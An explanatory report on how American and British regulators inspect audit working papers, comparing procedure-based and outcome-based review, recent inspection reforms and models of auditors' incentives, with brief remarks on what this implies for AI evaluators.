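# Inspecting audit working papers: judging auditors by procedure, and what it implies for AI evaluators

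## Judging an audit by its file rather than by its result

In an audit inspection, a regulator reviews work that a company's auditor has already finished. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines those accounts and gives an opinion on them. Inspectors later pick some of these audits, read the auditor's files and judge whether the work supported the opinion. In the United States the inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002. In the United Kingdom it is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which inspects the audits of "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

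Neither body waits to see whether the accounts prove wrong. A good grade means that the auditor did enough work at the time, and an auditor can fail even if the accounts were correct. Some accounting researchers think this is the wrong test. Regulators use it largely because of what auditors promise and because people rarely find out whether a set of accounts was correct.

### The opinion and the working papers

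A clean audit opinion states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects". A misstatement is an error or omission in the accounts, and it is material if it is big or important enough to matter to people who rely on them. The opinion does not guarantee that no material misstatement remains. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty. Auditors do this by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an "appropriately low level". The PCAOB attaches no number to that phrase, but *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) cites 5% as a common rule of thumb.

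Textbooks break audit risk into a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the audit then misses it. Multiplied together, they give the overall audit risk. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 25%, and so can do less testing than at a company with poor controls. The amount of work needed depends on a judgement about the company, so two auditors can do very different amounts of work and both do the job properly.

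The auditor records that judgement in the working papers, or audit file. *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's documentation standard, defines them as the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions. A file holds plans, memoranda, correspondence, outsiders' confirmations of balances, lists of the items the team tested, and the names of the people who did and reviewed the work. It must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it got and what it concluded. The PCAOB adapted this requirement from a US General Accounting Office standard for government audits.

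Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue, and record how they settled disagreements within the team. They have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the final file. After that, they may add papers with a date, a name and a reason, but they may not delete anything, and they must keep the file for seven years. If a gap is found later, the auditor must show with persuasive evidence that the work was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

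Rules like these allow someone outside the audit team to review its work. They also mean that inspectors grade a written record, so a team that thought hard but wrote little can look much like one that did not think.

### How often the truth comes out

An alternative to reading files is to count the audits that went wrong. Researchers usually count restatements, which are companies' corrections of accounts they have already published. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* separates "Big R" restatements, which correct errors that were material to the earlier accounts, from "little r" restatements, which correct errors that were not. PCAOB staff, in *Data Points* (2025), put the rate of Big R restatements at around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024.

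That 3% covers only the errors that somebody found. As Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, point out, the likelihood of a restatement is itself a product:

P(restatement) = P(misstatement) × P(discovery, given a misstatement)

A low rate of discovered errors can mean that few accounts are wrong or that few of the wrong ones are discovered, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

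Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to try to measure the chance that misconduct is discovered. Andersen audited the energy company Enron and roughly a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with journalists and short sellers, searched the clients' accounts much harder than anyone was searching other companies' accounts. They compared how often misconduct surfaced in the two groups, counting only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001, because the extra scrutiny came too late to deter it.

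If former Andersen clients and other companies were equally prone to misconduct, dividing the discovery rate at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives the share of misconduct that ordinary scrutiny finds. The true share can only be lower, since the people searching Andersen's old clients presumably missed some cases too. The ratio was 0.34 for restatements and 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed. The best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Restatements for reasons other than clerical errors affected about 13% of large companies in an average year between 1997 and 2005. Dividing that by a third gives roughly the paper's headline figure, that 41% of companies were misreporting in an average year. The estimate for securities fraud was 10%.

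The comparison assumes that Andersen's clients had been no worse than other auditors' clients. Dyck and colleagues defend this assumption by citing earlier studies that found no difference in restatements. The age of the data is a bigger worry, because most of the period they cover predates the reforms that followed Enron. Doxey and colleagues doubt that the figures still apply, and they put much more trust in the restatement rate as a measure of misstatement. In their data, the share of audited accounts that companies later restated fell from about 8.5% for 2005 to between 1% and 2% in recent years. They accept that some misstatements are never discovered but consider the number unknowable, noting that a model by Zakolyukina (2018) implies that anywhere from 2% to 22% of chief executives misstate earnings each year.

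This disagreement greatly affects the estimated share of accounts that are materially wrong. If ordinary scrutiny still found only a third of material errors, a 3% restatement rate would imply that about 9% of accounts were materially wrong, well above the 5% rule of thumb. The recent rates of 1% to 2% would imply 3% to 6%, a range that includes 5%.

Even errors that are eventually found take time to surface. Singer and Zhang studied 3,465 misstatements from 2000 to 2013 and found that misstatements in annual accounts lasted 1.8 years on average. Doxey and colleagues report an average of about 1.5 years for material restatements. Both averages exclude errors that nobody has found. Discovery also depends on who is looking. Misstatements at former Andersen clients ended sooner than those at comparable companies that had kept their old auditor.

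The rarity of restatements also makes it harder to judge one audit team than a whole market. If 3% of audits lead to a restatement and audits are independent of one another, an ordinary team has a 74% chance of a clean record over ten audits. A team whose audits go wrong twice as often still has a 54% chance, so ten clean results barely help to tell the two apart.

### Four combinations of work and accounts

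Process review means judging an audit by whether the procedure was adequate when the auditor carried it out. Outcome review means judging it by what later emerges about the accounts. Both good and bad work can precede either a right or a wrong result, so there are four cases.

| Auditor's work | Accounts | Process review | Outcome review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Right | Pass | Pass |
| Adequate | Wrong | Pass | Fail, if the misstatement surfaces |
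| Inadequate | Right | Fail, if inspectors read the weak part of the file | Pass |
| Inadequate | Wrong | Fail, if inspectors read the weak part of the file | Fail, if the misstatement surfaces |

An auditor can do adequate work and still miss that the accounts are wrong, for example when a company's managers and one of its customers collude to forge documents that a competent auditor would accept. A reviewer who judges this audit by its result blames the auditor for a risk that reasonable assurance explicitly does not eliminate.

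Doxey and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a thought experiment, although they argue against the moral people usually draw from it. Auditor A does almost no work and Auditor B conducts a thorough audit, but both issue a standard clean opinion. Most companies' accounts contain no material misstatement, so both opinions are probably correct. Judged by outcome alone, the two audits are equally good, and A's is cheaper. But A would have missed a material error had there been one, and only inspecting the file can reveal this before such an error is missed.

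They reply that the worry about A is really about accuracy, because over enough audits A's opinions would start to go wrong. On this view, procedure matters as a means to accurate opinions and is not part of what makes an audit good by definition. To test whether the people who hire auditors agree, they asked 17 members of company audit committees to choose between pairs of hypothetical audit teams. Accuracy explained more of the choices than any other attribute, including the team's inspection record, although its lead over good communication was not statistically significant. When one team was better on accuracy and worse on all five other attributes, 5 of the 17 chose the more accurate team.

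The survey suggests that audit committees care about accuracy, but it gave them each team's true accuracy over its last ten audits, which no real committee has. A real committee sees restatements, which arrive late and leave out errors nobody has found. The argument for judging auditors by outcomes works best for a whole market watched over many years, which is how Doxey and colleagues use it. It works much less well for deciding whether a particular team did its job last spring.

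The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), a membership body for national inspectors, explained in its *Report on 2015 Survey of Inspection Findings* (2016) that its members do not measure an auditor's performance by whether the accounts contained a misstatement. A company's managers bear the primary responsibility for the accounts, while the auditor is responsible for meeting standards "designed to position the auditor to detect a material misstatement" if there is one. IFIAR said it did not count the misstatements behind its members' findings partly because many members have no mandate to decide whether accounts are wrong, and a finding generally comes well before anyone settles the matter.

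American inspectors work under a similar limit. They see the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. In *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026), a report on one of the six largest American audit firms, the PCAOB found that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion in 10 of the 29 audits reviewed. One of the ten led to a restatement.

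The same gap shows up over a longer period. Doxey and colleagues count 4,412 audits that the PCAOB found deficient between August 2004 and July 2021, and 233 restatements that its inspections uncovered, or about one for every 19 deficient audits. They find this surprisingly low, given that inspectors mostly select risky audits. The 233 is a minimum, since inspectors cannot search a company's books for errors the auditor might have missed. Better evidence comes from IFIAR, which reports that many regulators make the firm go back and do the missing work, and that this often turns up no material misstatement, though the firm signed the original opinion and has reason to hope for that result. In most audits that fail inspection, the work was probably inadequate but the accounts were right, and a review based on outcomes would pass all of these audits.

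### From peer review to public inspectors

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other. Under a scheme set up in 1977 by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), member firms that audited listed companies had another firm review their quality controls and a sample of their audit files every three years. Each firm chose its own reviewer. Around the turn of 2002, weeks after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Andersen, a clean peer review report. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, which later compared peer review with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), found no evidence that peer review opinions distinguished good auditors from bad ones.

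Enron acknowledged an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, in October 2001. In June 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in 2005, by which time the firm had almost ceased to exist. Also in June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment. The outcomes at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, which created a body that judges auditors by their procedure.

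The Act ended self-regulation for auditors of listed companies and replaced it with the PCAOB, which the SEC supervises. According to the Federal Register (2024), the board adopted the AICPA's basic auditing standards on an interim basis in 2003, and *AS 1000* replaces a group of them. The PCAOB must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It must also publish a report on each inspection. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes this duty as unique among American regulators with inspection powers. The board's position has weakened recently. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget.

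Britain made the same change with less upheaval. From 1991 the accountants' professional institutes registered auditors and monitored their work. After Enron collapsed, the government reviewed this system, and in 2004 an Audit Inspection Unit under the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) took over inspecting the most important audits, mainly those of listed companies. The institutes continued to monitor the rest under the FRC's oversight.

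Two decades of public inspection have produced evidence on whether it improved audits, and some on how firms respond. Firms might audit better, write better files, or move effort to the parts of an audit that inspectors prefer to read. AI evaluators, the people and bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and report a conclusion, have no comparable history. They too can be wrong without anyone finding out, but it is an open question how much of the auditors' arrangement would apply to them.

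## How American and British inspectors select and grade an audit file

The main tasks the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives PCAOB inspectors are to review selected audits and to evaluate whether the firm's quality control system is sufficient (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019). A quality control system is a firm's arrangements for keeping its audits up to standard, such as how it trains staff, promotes partners, accepts clients and checks finished work. American inspectors have concentrated on individual files and judged the wider system largely from what they found there. British inspectors also based their grades on individual audits. In 2026 both regulators began to shift their attention from the files to the systems.

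### How the PCAOB chooses what to read

Inspectors choose which audits to review at each annual or three-yearly inspection, and the firm has no say. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, they choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and they usually take the firm's most recently completed work.

Inspectors read only selected parts of each audit file, so a clean result covers only those parts. They choose focus areas, such as revenue or the value of a loan book, and generally favour areas that are complex, that matter a lot to the accounts, that carry a higher risk of material misstatement, or in which auditors keep making the same mistakes. They may also check matters outside the accounts, such as whether the auditor was independent of the client.

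Because inspectors seek out risky audits, the share of inspected audits that fail is not an estimate of how often the firm's audits fail overall. The PCAOB warns that its reports are not a "balanced report card". The FRC tells readers not to extrapolate from the audits it selects to all of a firm's work.

### What the file has to show

By the time inspectors ask for a file, the auditor has normally closed it. American auditors have 14 days to close a file, but only to put the papers in order. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the team to finish its testing, and supervisors to finish their reviews, before the report goes out. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the Federal Register. Bramwell writes in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter a file improperly. The 14-day limit applied first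 to the largest firms, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to all other firms a year later.

An inspector must be able to retrace the work from the file. If the team tested a sample of invoices, for example, it must record enough to identify them, such as a note that it started with invoice 452 in the sales journal and took every 40th one after that. The standard requires a fuller record for figures that depend more on judgement, such as accounting estimates. The team must also write an engagement completion document that identifies every significant issue in the audit, including errors the client left uncorrected, serious difficulties in carrying out tests, and disagreements about the final conclusions.

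Inspectors interview the audit team as well as reading its papers, but an oral explanation can only clarify written evidence, not replace it. If a dated email shows that the team did the work, the auditor can still add an explanation to the file. An auditor without such evidence must turn to another standard, *AS 2901*, which covers how to respond to deficiencies after the report is issued. An amended version of *AS 1215* takes effect on 15 December 2026 but does not change these rules.

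The British counterpart is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 230* (2025), the national edition of an international standard. British auditors have much longer than American auditors to close a file. *Audit file assembly* (2024), guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the limit as 60 days from the date of the audit report. After that, the firm must have a way to safeguard the completed file. ICAEW wrote the guidance after its monitoring visits found firms falling short in this area.

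### From a written comment to a published finding

A PCAOB inspector who suspects a deficiency first discusses it with the firm and may look at more of the file. If the concern remains, the inspection team describes it in a written comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in the inspection report, and in which part.

| Part of the report | What it contains | Who can read it |
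|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed | Everyone |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | Everyone |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence, including some that the firm reported itself | Everyone |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | Only the firm and regulators, unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months |

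A Part I.A deficiency may concern the auditor's opinion on the accounts, the separate opinion that auditors of larger American companies give on the client's internal controls over financial reporting, or both. It does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. It also does not establish misconduct, although inspectors can refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC. The firm may have done the missing work by the time the report comes out.

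Before the PCAOB issues its report, the audit firm sees a draft and has 30 days to send the Board a letter disputing it. The Board can change any finding for any reason, for example because it thinks its staff read a standard too strictly. This account comes from *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) by King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors and urges them to challenge findings more often.

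A firm that still disagrees with the final report has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, normally only on points it has already disputed in writing. The SEC has 30 days to decide whether to hear the case. If it agrees, it has 75 more days to rule, unless it has good cause to take longer. Meanwhile, the PCAOB publishes the report with the disputed passages blacked out. The SEC can reject or modify a finding if it is "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the Act, a test that SEC staff have called a "high hurdle".

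Outsiders can only guess how often firms win these reviews. The PCAOB reissued a report from December 2025 and replaced the label that marked a blacked-out passage as pending review. King & Spalding infers from this that the audit firm had succeeded. A report from September 2025 was still labelled "pending" in July 2026, long after the usual time limits would have run out.

Part II covers the firm's quality control. Inspectors may look at the firm's leadership, how it evaluates and pays partners, how it decides which clients to accept, how it uses the work of foreign affiliates, and how it monitors its own audits. They sometimes review an audit that the firm's internal inspectors have already checked and compare the results. They also consider whether deficiencies in separate audits have a common cause. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to address each criticism to the Board's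 satisfaction. The Board publishes only the criticisms that the firm fails to address in that time, and the firm can ask the SEC to review the Board's decision before publication.

In 2026, PCAOB staff illustrated the inspection timetable with a firm that they inspect every year. Between April and August 2025, inspectors review audits of accounts for the year to December 2024. Their report is dated 31 March 2026, and the public part comes out by the end of June. The firm has until 31 March 2027 to fix any Part II problems, and the staff aim for the Board to rule by 31 July 2027. Investors could therefore first hear about a Part II weakness more than two and a half years after the financial year ended. The wait has sometimes been longer in the past, when the Board took three years to rule after the firm's 12 months ended.

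### The FRC's four grades

The FRC inspects the larger British firms every year and generally inspects the others every three years, though it can extend the gap to six. Its *Audit Quality Review (overview)* (2023) explains that the FRC selects audits partly by risk and partly by industry, and that it announces its priority sectors. Until 2026 it also aimed to cover the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies, over five years. Its inspectors concentrate on the evidence and the main judgements in the areas they select, rather than working through a checklist of every rule. They discuss problems with the partner in charge and record good practice, which PCAOB reports leave out.

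Each graded audit then receives one of four marks.

| Grade | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 1. Good | Nothing significant enough to report |
| 2. Limited improvements required | One or more "other" findings, but no key findings |
| 3. Improvements required | One or more key findings that call for more substantive improvements |
| 4. Significant improvements required | Significant concerns about the evidence, the key judgements or another substantive matter such as independence |

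The FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, which covers key findings from the 2023/24 and 2024/25 inspection cycles, defines a key finding as one that concerns the sufficiency or quality of the evidence, the appropriateness of a key judgement, or another important matter. The worst finding determines the grade, so a single key finding lowers an otherwise excellent audit to a 3 or a 4, while an audit with ten "other" findings still gets a 2.

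The FRC asks the firm to propose an action for every finding in its report. If an audit gets a 3 or a 4, the FRC may order remedial work or assess whether the opinion remains appropriate, and it always considers enforcement. Like a Part I.A deficiency, a 4 does not necessarily mean that the opinion or the accounts were wrong.

The two regulators also differ in what they keep confidential. The FRC sends its report on each audit to the firm and to the chair of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor. The law makes these reports confidential, so investors see only combined results and anonymised findings. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) has an appendix for each of the six largest firms and one shared by the next six, but firms receive their detailed action plans privately. The FRC can also attach conditions to a firm's registration, which it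 usually does not publish.

The PCAOB publishes a description of each deficient audit but identifies the company only by a letter and, in most cases, its industry. An American investor can read what an auditor got wrong at "Issuer A" without knowing whether to worry about a particular company.

### An invented example: the gym chain

Companies must write down an asset that can no longer earn back the value recorded for it in the accounts. Accountants call this an impairment, and testing for it usually involves a forecast.

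Suppose a company carries a chain of gyms in its accounts at $200 million. Its managers expect the gyms to bring in $20 million of cash next year and expect that amount to grow by 3% a year indefinitely. They discount future cash at 12% a year. The standard formula for a steadily growing stream of payments gives:

value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate) = 20 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ≈ $222 million

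This is more than $200 million, so the managers record no impairment. But the valuation depends heavily on the growth rate. At 2% growth the chain is worth exactly $200 million. At 1% it is worth about $182 million, and the company would have to write off $18 million. Suppose an error of $10 million would be material.

The audit file shows that the team checked the arithmetic and traced the starting figures to the company's records. Its only line on the growth rate says that managers consider 3% reasonable. Nobody compared the forecast with the chain's past growth, which averaged 1%, or with outside forecasts, and nobody calculated the effect of a lower rate. When inspectors ask, the partner says she argued over the rate with the finance director for an hour. She has no email, note or draft to support her account, so the inspectors cannot count it as evidence.

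This would very probably be a Part I.A deficiency under the American system, because a material write-down depended on the growth rate and the team's only support for the rate was the managers' word. Part I.B would suit a lesser lapse, such as testing the rate properly but leaving the issue out of the engagement completion document.

Under the British system, weak evidence for a key judgement is a key finding, so the audit could get a 3 at best. It might get a 4 if the inspectors' concerns were significant, for example because the team had noticed the 1% growth record and ignored it. Inspectors use their judgement to decide between the two grades. Failures like this are common. Of the key findings on impairment that the FRC reported from the two cycles, 68% concerned how auditors challenged and evaluated managers' assumptions.

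Suppose the gyms do grow by 3% a year for the next five years. Both grades still stand, because inspectors judge the evidence the team had when it signed. If four in five such forecasts prove right, four in five teams that accept them without testing will look competent in hindsight. A team that tested the 3% against membership contracts and outside forecasts, and recorded good reasons for accepting it, would pass even if a recession then closed half the gyms.

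The later growth would not prove that the accounts had been right, because a reckless forecast can come true by luck. The auditor has to judge whether the managers' assumptions were reasonable and supportable at the time. A reviewer who looked only at outcomes would struggle to say what the correct figure had been for an estimate like this one.

The firm could also do the missing work later and find solid support for 3%. The accounts would then not change, but the PCAOB could still list the audit in Part I.A.

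### The move towards quality control systems in 2026

In *An evolved audit supervision approach* (March 2026), the FRC, the British regulator, put firms' quality control systems, which it calls "systems of quality management", at the centre of its supervision. It began phasing in the change in April, starting with the twelve largest firms. It will grade fewer files at firms that consistently audit well, and it has dropped its five-year aim for the FTSE 350.

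The FRC will add ungraded file reviews to follow up earlier problems, examine one topic across many audits, or check whether a firm's internal inspections are reliable. Each of the twelve largest firms will also get an annual private letter with the supervisor's priorities. Hinks (2026), in *FRC unveils details of audit regulation changes*, described the result as fewer inspections and more reliance on firms' own processes. In its July review, the FRC responded to this kind of reading by insisting that it was targeting its effort better and had not reduced it.

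In the United States, the change starts with a new standard, *QC 1000*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. It replaces quality control standards that the PCAOB took over from the accountants' professional body in 2003. As the PCAOB explains, each firm must set quality objectives, identify the risks to meeting them, design responses, and monitor whether the responses work. The firm must also evaluate its whole quality control system every year and report the result to the PCAOB on a non-public form within 60 days.

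The PCAOB released the standard in May 2024 and originally meant it to apply from December 2025. It postponed the date by a year because some firms were struggling to prepare, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of Quality Control Standard* (2025). On 9 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) also loosened several requirements:

- Firms no longer need an "External QC Function", a role that would have brought an outsider's view to the largest firms' evaluations of their own systems.
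- A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to look for similar ones elsewhere only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion.
- Firms can choose the date of their annual evaluation, which the original standard fixed at 30 September.
- Firms must keep records of their quality control system for five years, down from seven.

Audit firms welcomed the changes. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents them, argued in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on QC 1000 Targeted Amendments* (2026) that unclear or impractical requirements can divert resources from work that improves audits. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*) and left the December start date unchanged (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting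 quality regulation comes*).

### The staff's sketch of a new American inspection

PCAOB staff have outlined how inspections might build on *QC 1000*. They did so in discussion slides for the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside advisers that the PCAOB launched in May 2026. When the PCAOB (2026) posted the slides in August, it stated that the Board had not approved or adopted them.

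In the slides, PCAOB staff would assess each firm's risk before deciding how much to inspect. For a firm inspected every year, the illustrative figures are 10 to 25 traditional file reviews if the risk is lower and 25 to 60 if it is higher. For a firm on the three-year cycle, they are 1 to 5 if the risk is lower and 1 to 10 if it is higher. Inspectors would also review audits chosen for particular risks, and further files to test specific quality controls. At lower-risk firms, they could rely partly on the firm's own tests of its controls, after repeating some of those tests.

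Staff would also replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a single public section and a three-level severity scale. The top level, "audit failure" or "not independent", would apply when a firm lacked the evidence for its opinion and needs to do more work, or may not have been independent of its client. "Improvement required" would cover significant breaches where the rest of the evidence makes a material misstatement unlikely. Everything less serious would fall under "no / limited improvement required".

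Some findings now in Part I.A would move down to the middle step. The reports would no longer include minor Part I.B breaches, but would include some significant findings they now omit.

Staff list several factors for judging severity, including how large the error could have been and the results of any repair work the firm did afterwards. In the gym example, the auditor might therefore get a milder grade if a repeat test supported 3% growth. Inspectors, who now judge the auditor by the evidence it had when it signed, would then also give a little weight to outcomes.

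The slides also cover the use of AI in inspections. About 90% of the inspection division's data is unstructured, mostly in Word and Excel files. The staff's plans for June 2026 included piloting AI assistants for tasks such as comment forms and quality control evaluations. In the longer term, staff envisage that AI models will review focus areas and quality control records first, and that people will follow up and make the final decisions.

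### Arguments over the shift

PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis makes the fullest case for the American change in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. Inspectors now read a limited, non-statistical sample of a firm's audits and infer from it how well the firm's whole system works, with little direct testing of the system. Logothetis argues that this is backwards, because good and bad audits both come from the system. Fixing the system could improve every audit the firm does, including those inspectors don't read.

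He gives Andersen as an example. He says its local offices had grown so independent that even when people at the firm knew the right accounting answer, nothing ensured that the firm would use it. In Britain, Anthony Barrett, the FRC's head of supervision, argued in City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision* that a model designed for 2018 no longer fits the market as well.

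Another of Logothetis's examples shows why inspectors should keep reading files. The auditor of Adelphia, an American company at the centre of a scandal in the early 2000s, had a system that correctly flagged the audit as risky and assigned a special review partner to it. The authorities alleged that this partner was not an effective check on the final audit. The system appeared to have worked, and an inspector would have had to read the Adelphia file to see that it had failed. Logothetis accepts that file reviews are still needed. He promises to keep a baseline of ordinary ones and says that inspectors may in some cases look at more files than before.

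The FRC's own results also suggest caution. In its July 2026 review, the FRC found that most of the largest firms were strengthening their systems, but this was "not yet always translating" into consistently good audits. When the FRC consulted on its plans, people who rely on audits stressed the value of file inspections as an independent check. Smaller firms worried that lighter inspection of the big firms would shift the burden onto them.

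Smaller samples would also make bad firms harder to spot. If a firm botches one audit in five, 10 randomly chosen files have an 11% chance of all being sound. With 25 files, the chance falls to 0.4%. Targeted reviews would help, but the staff would assess risk partly from the firm's evaluation of itself. A firm that overrates its own system might then face fewer of the file reviews that could prove it wrong.

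Investors could also see less of what inspectors find. American law keeps quality control criticisms confidential for at least 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem, so inspectors who look for faults mainly in firms' systems may find more that they cannot publish. Logothetis says that he does not want less transparent reports. But the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has said in remarks quoted by King & Spalding that a fresh look at inspections could help "avoid unnecessary inspection findings". If the published deficiency rate falls after the redesign, the cause could be better audits, smaller samples or a more lenient scale.

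## What theory and laboratory experiments predict when only procedure is judged

Inspectors grade what is in the file, so a team that expects an inspection has a reason to do more of the work that leaves a record there, such as comparing the gym chain's 3% forecast with its past growth. The partner could uncover the problem by spending an hour thinking about whether the finance director's story makes sense, but that hour may leave no record. Whether the audit improves depends largely on whether the extra recorded work takes time away from this kind of thinking.

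### Checkable work and invisible judgement

Suppose a team divides its time between checkable work, such as tests and memos, and judgement that no inspector can see. Both make the team less likely to miss an error, which reduces its expected losses from lawsuits and lost clients. The first hour of each kind of work saves the team $199.50, and each further hour of that kind saves $1 less than the one before. If an hour costs the team $100, it will do 100 hours of each kind, because the next hour would save only $99.50.

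Inspection adds an expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of selection × chance of a finding × cost of a finding

Suppose inspectors select one audit in ten, and a finding costs the team $120,000 in repair work, lost pay and damage to its reputation. A selected file with no checkable work is certain to get a finding, and each checkable hour lowers that chance by half a percentage point. A team that does 100 checkable hours faces an expected penalty of 10% × 50% × $120,000 = $6,000. One more checkable hour cuts the penalty by $60, while an extra hour of judgement leaves it unchanged.

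The $60 works like a subsidy for checkable work. What the team does with it depends on how easily it can get more hours.

| Situation | Checkable hours | Judgement hours | Total hours | Chance of a finding if selected | Expected losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | $30,000 |
| Inspection, and the budget allows only 200 hours | 130 | 70 | 200 | 35% | $29,100 |
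| Inspection, and each hour beyond 200 costs $1 more than the last | 140 | 80 | 220 | 30% | $31,000 |
| Inspection, and extra hours cost a steady $100 | 160 | 100 | 260 | 20% | $34,200 |

The last column counts only losses from missed errors, as a rough measure of how well the audit protects investors. If the team can buy more time at a steady price, inspection adds 60 hours of checkable work without reducing the time spent on judgement. If the budget is rigid, inspection only moves 30 hours from judgement to checkable work, and the audit becomes slightly worse. Between these extremes, the team works more hours in total but spends fewer on judgement, and the audit still improves a little. Inspection results get better in all three cases, so inspectors can't tell from a falling rate of findings which case applies.

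Suppose the firm does ten such audits and can tell in advance which one the inspectors will pick. If each hour of work costs a steady $100, unpredictable inspection would add 60 hours to each audit, or 600 in all. With advance knowledge, the firm adds 100 checkable hours to the audit it expects inspectors to read, which removes any chance of a finding, and adds nothing to the other nine. If the team also had a rigid budget of 200 hours, it would spend all of them on checkable work in that audit and none on judgement. The audit would pass inspection without a finding, but the expected losses it avoids would fall by a third, to $20,000.

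The same reasoning applies within a file if the auditor can guess the focus areas. Researchers have studied this possibility using data from real audits. Random selection limits the problem because every audit then has some chance of inspection.

Two assumptions make this model's predictions too pessimistic. The first is that the team was balancing the two kinds of work correctly before inspection began. A team that had been skipping basic tests could improve its audits by moving hours into them, even if its total hours were fixed. The second is that documenting a judgment doesn't improve the thinking behind it. A partner who has to write down why she accepted 3% growth may realize that she has no reason to accept it.

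### How minimum standards affect expertise

Gao and Zhang (2017), in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*, model a slower kind of damage, in which auditors stop investing in the skills that rules make less useful. In their model, an auditor examines a company that is about to invest in a project. The auditor misses a bad project with probability γ(1 − a), where a is the amount of audit work, from 0 to 1, and γ is that audit's riskiness. Before starting work, the auditor knows whether missing a bad project would mean repaying the investors' loss. Auditors who would have to repay it choose the amount of work that is best for society, while the others do as little as the rules allow.

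A standard sets a minimum, Q:

work done = the larger of Q and the amount the auditor would choose anyway

Before taking on a client, auditors can also spend money on expertise, which here means the ability to tell risky audits from safe ones. Gao and Zhang prove that a higher minimum always reduces how much expertise auditors acquire. Provided the minimum was not already excessive, raising it has these effects:

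| Setting | Audit fee | Audit quality | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple audits, where expertise is no use | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Complex audits, before auditors adjust their expertise | Rises | Rises | Can rise or fall |
| Complex audits, after auditors adjust their expertise | Rises | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

In an invented example, the right amount of work on an audit equals its risk, and risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An expert does 0.1 units of work on an audit with a risk of 0.1 and 0.9 units on one with a risk of 0.9. An auditor who can't tell the two apart does 0.5 on both. Expertise is valuable because it lets an auditor do less work on safe audits and more on risky ones. A required minimum of 0.5 doesn't change what the non-expert does, but it stops the expert from doing less on safe audits, which removes half the benefit of expertise. If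 the marginal cost of expertise rises in proportion to the amount acquired, as in one of the paper's examples, auditors will acquire half as much.

The minimum also forces auditors who would have done nothing to do 0.5, which is a big improvement. With these numbers, even if every auditor would have been an expert without the minimum, the average audit gets worse only if more than eight in nine auditors would have had to pay for their mistakes anyway. In this example, then, tighter standards lower quality only in a profession that was already skilled and well behaved. This fits Gao and Zhang's finding that the best minimum is lower when audits are complex and when auditors' incentives are already good.

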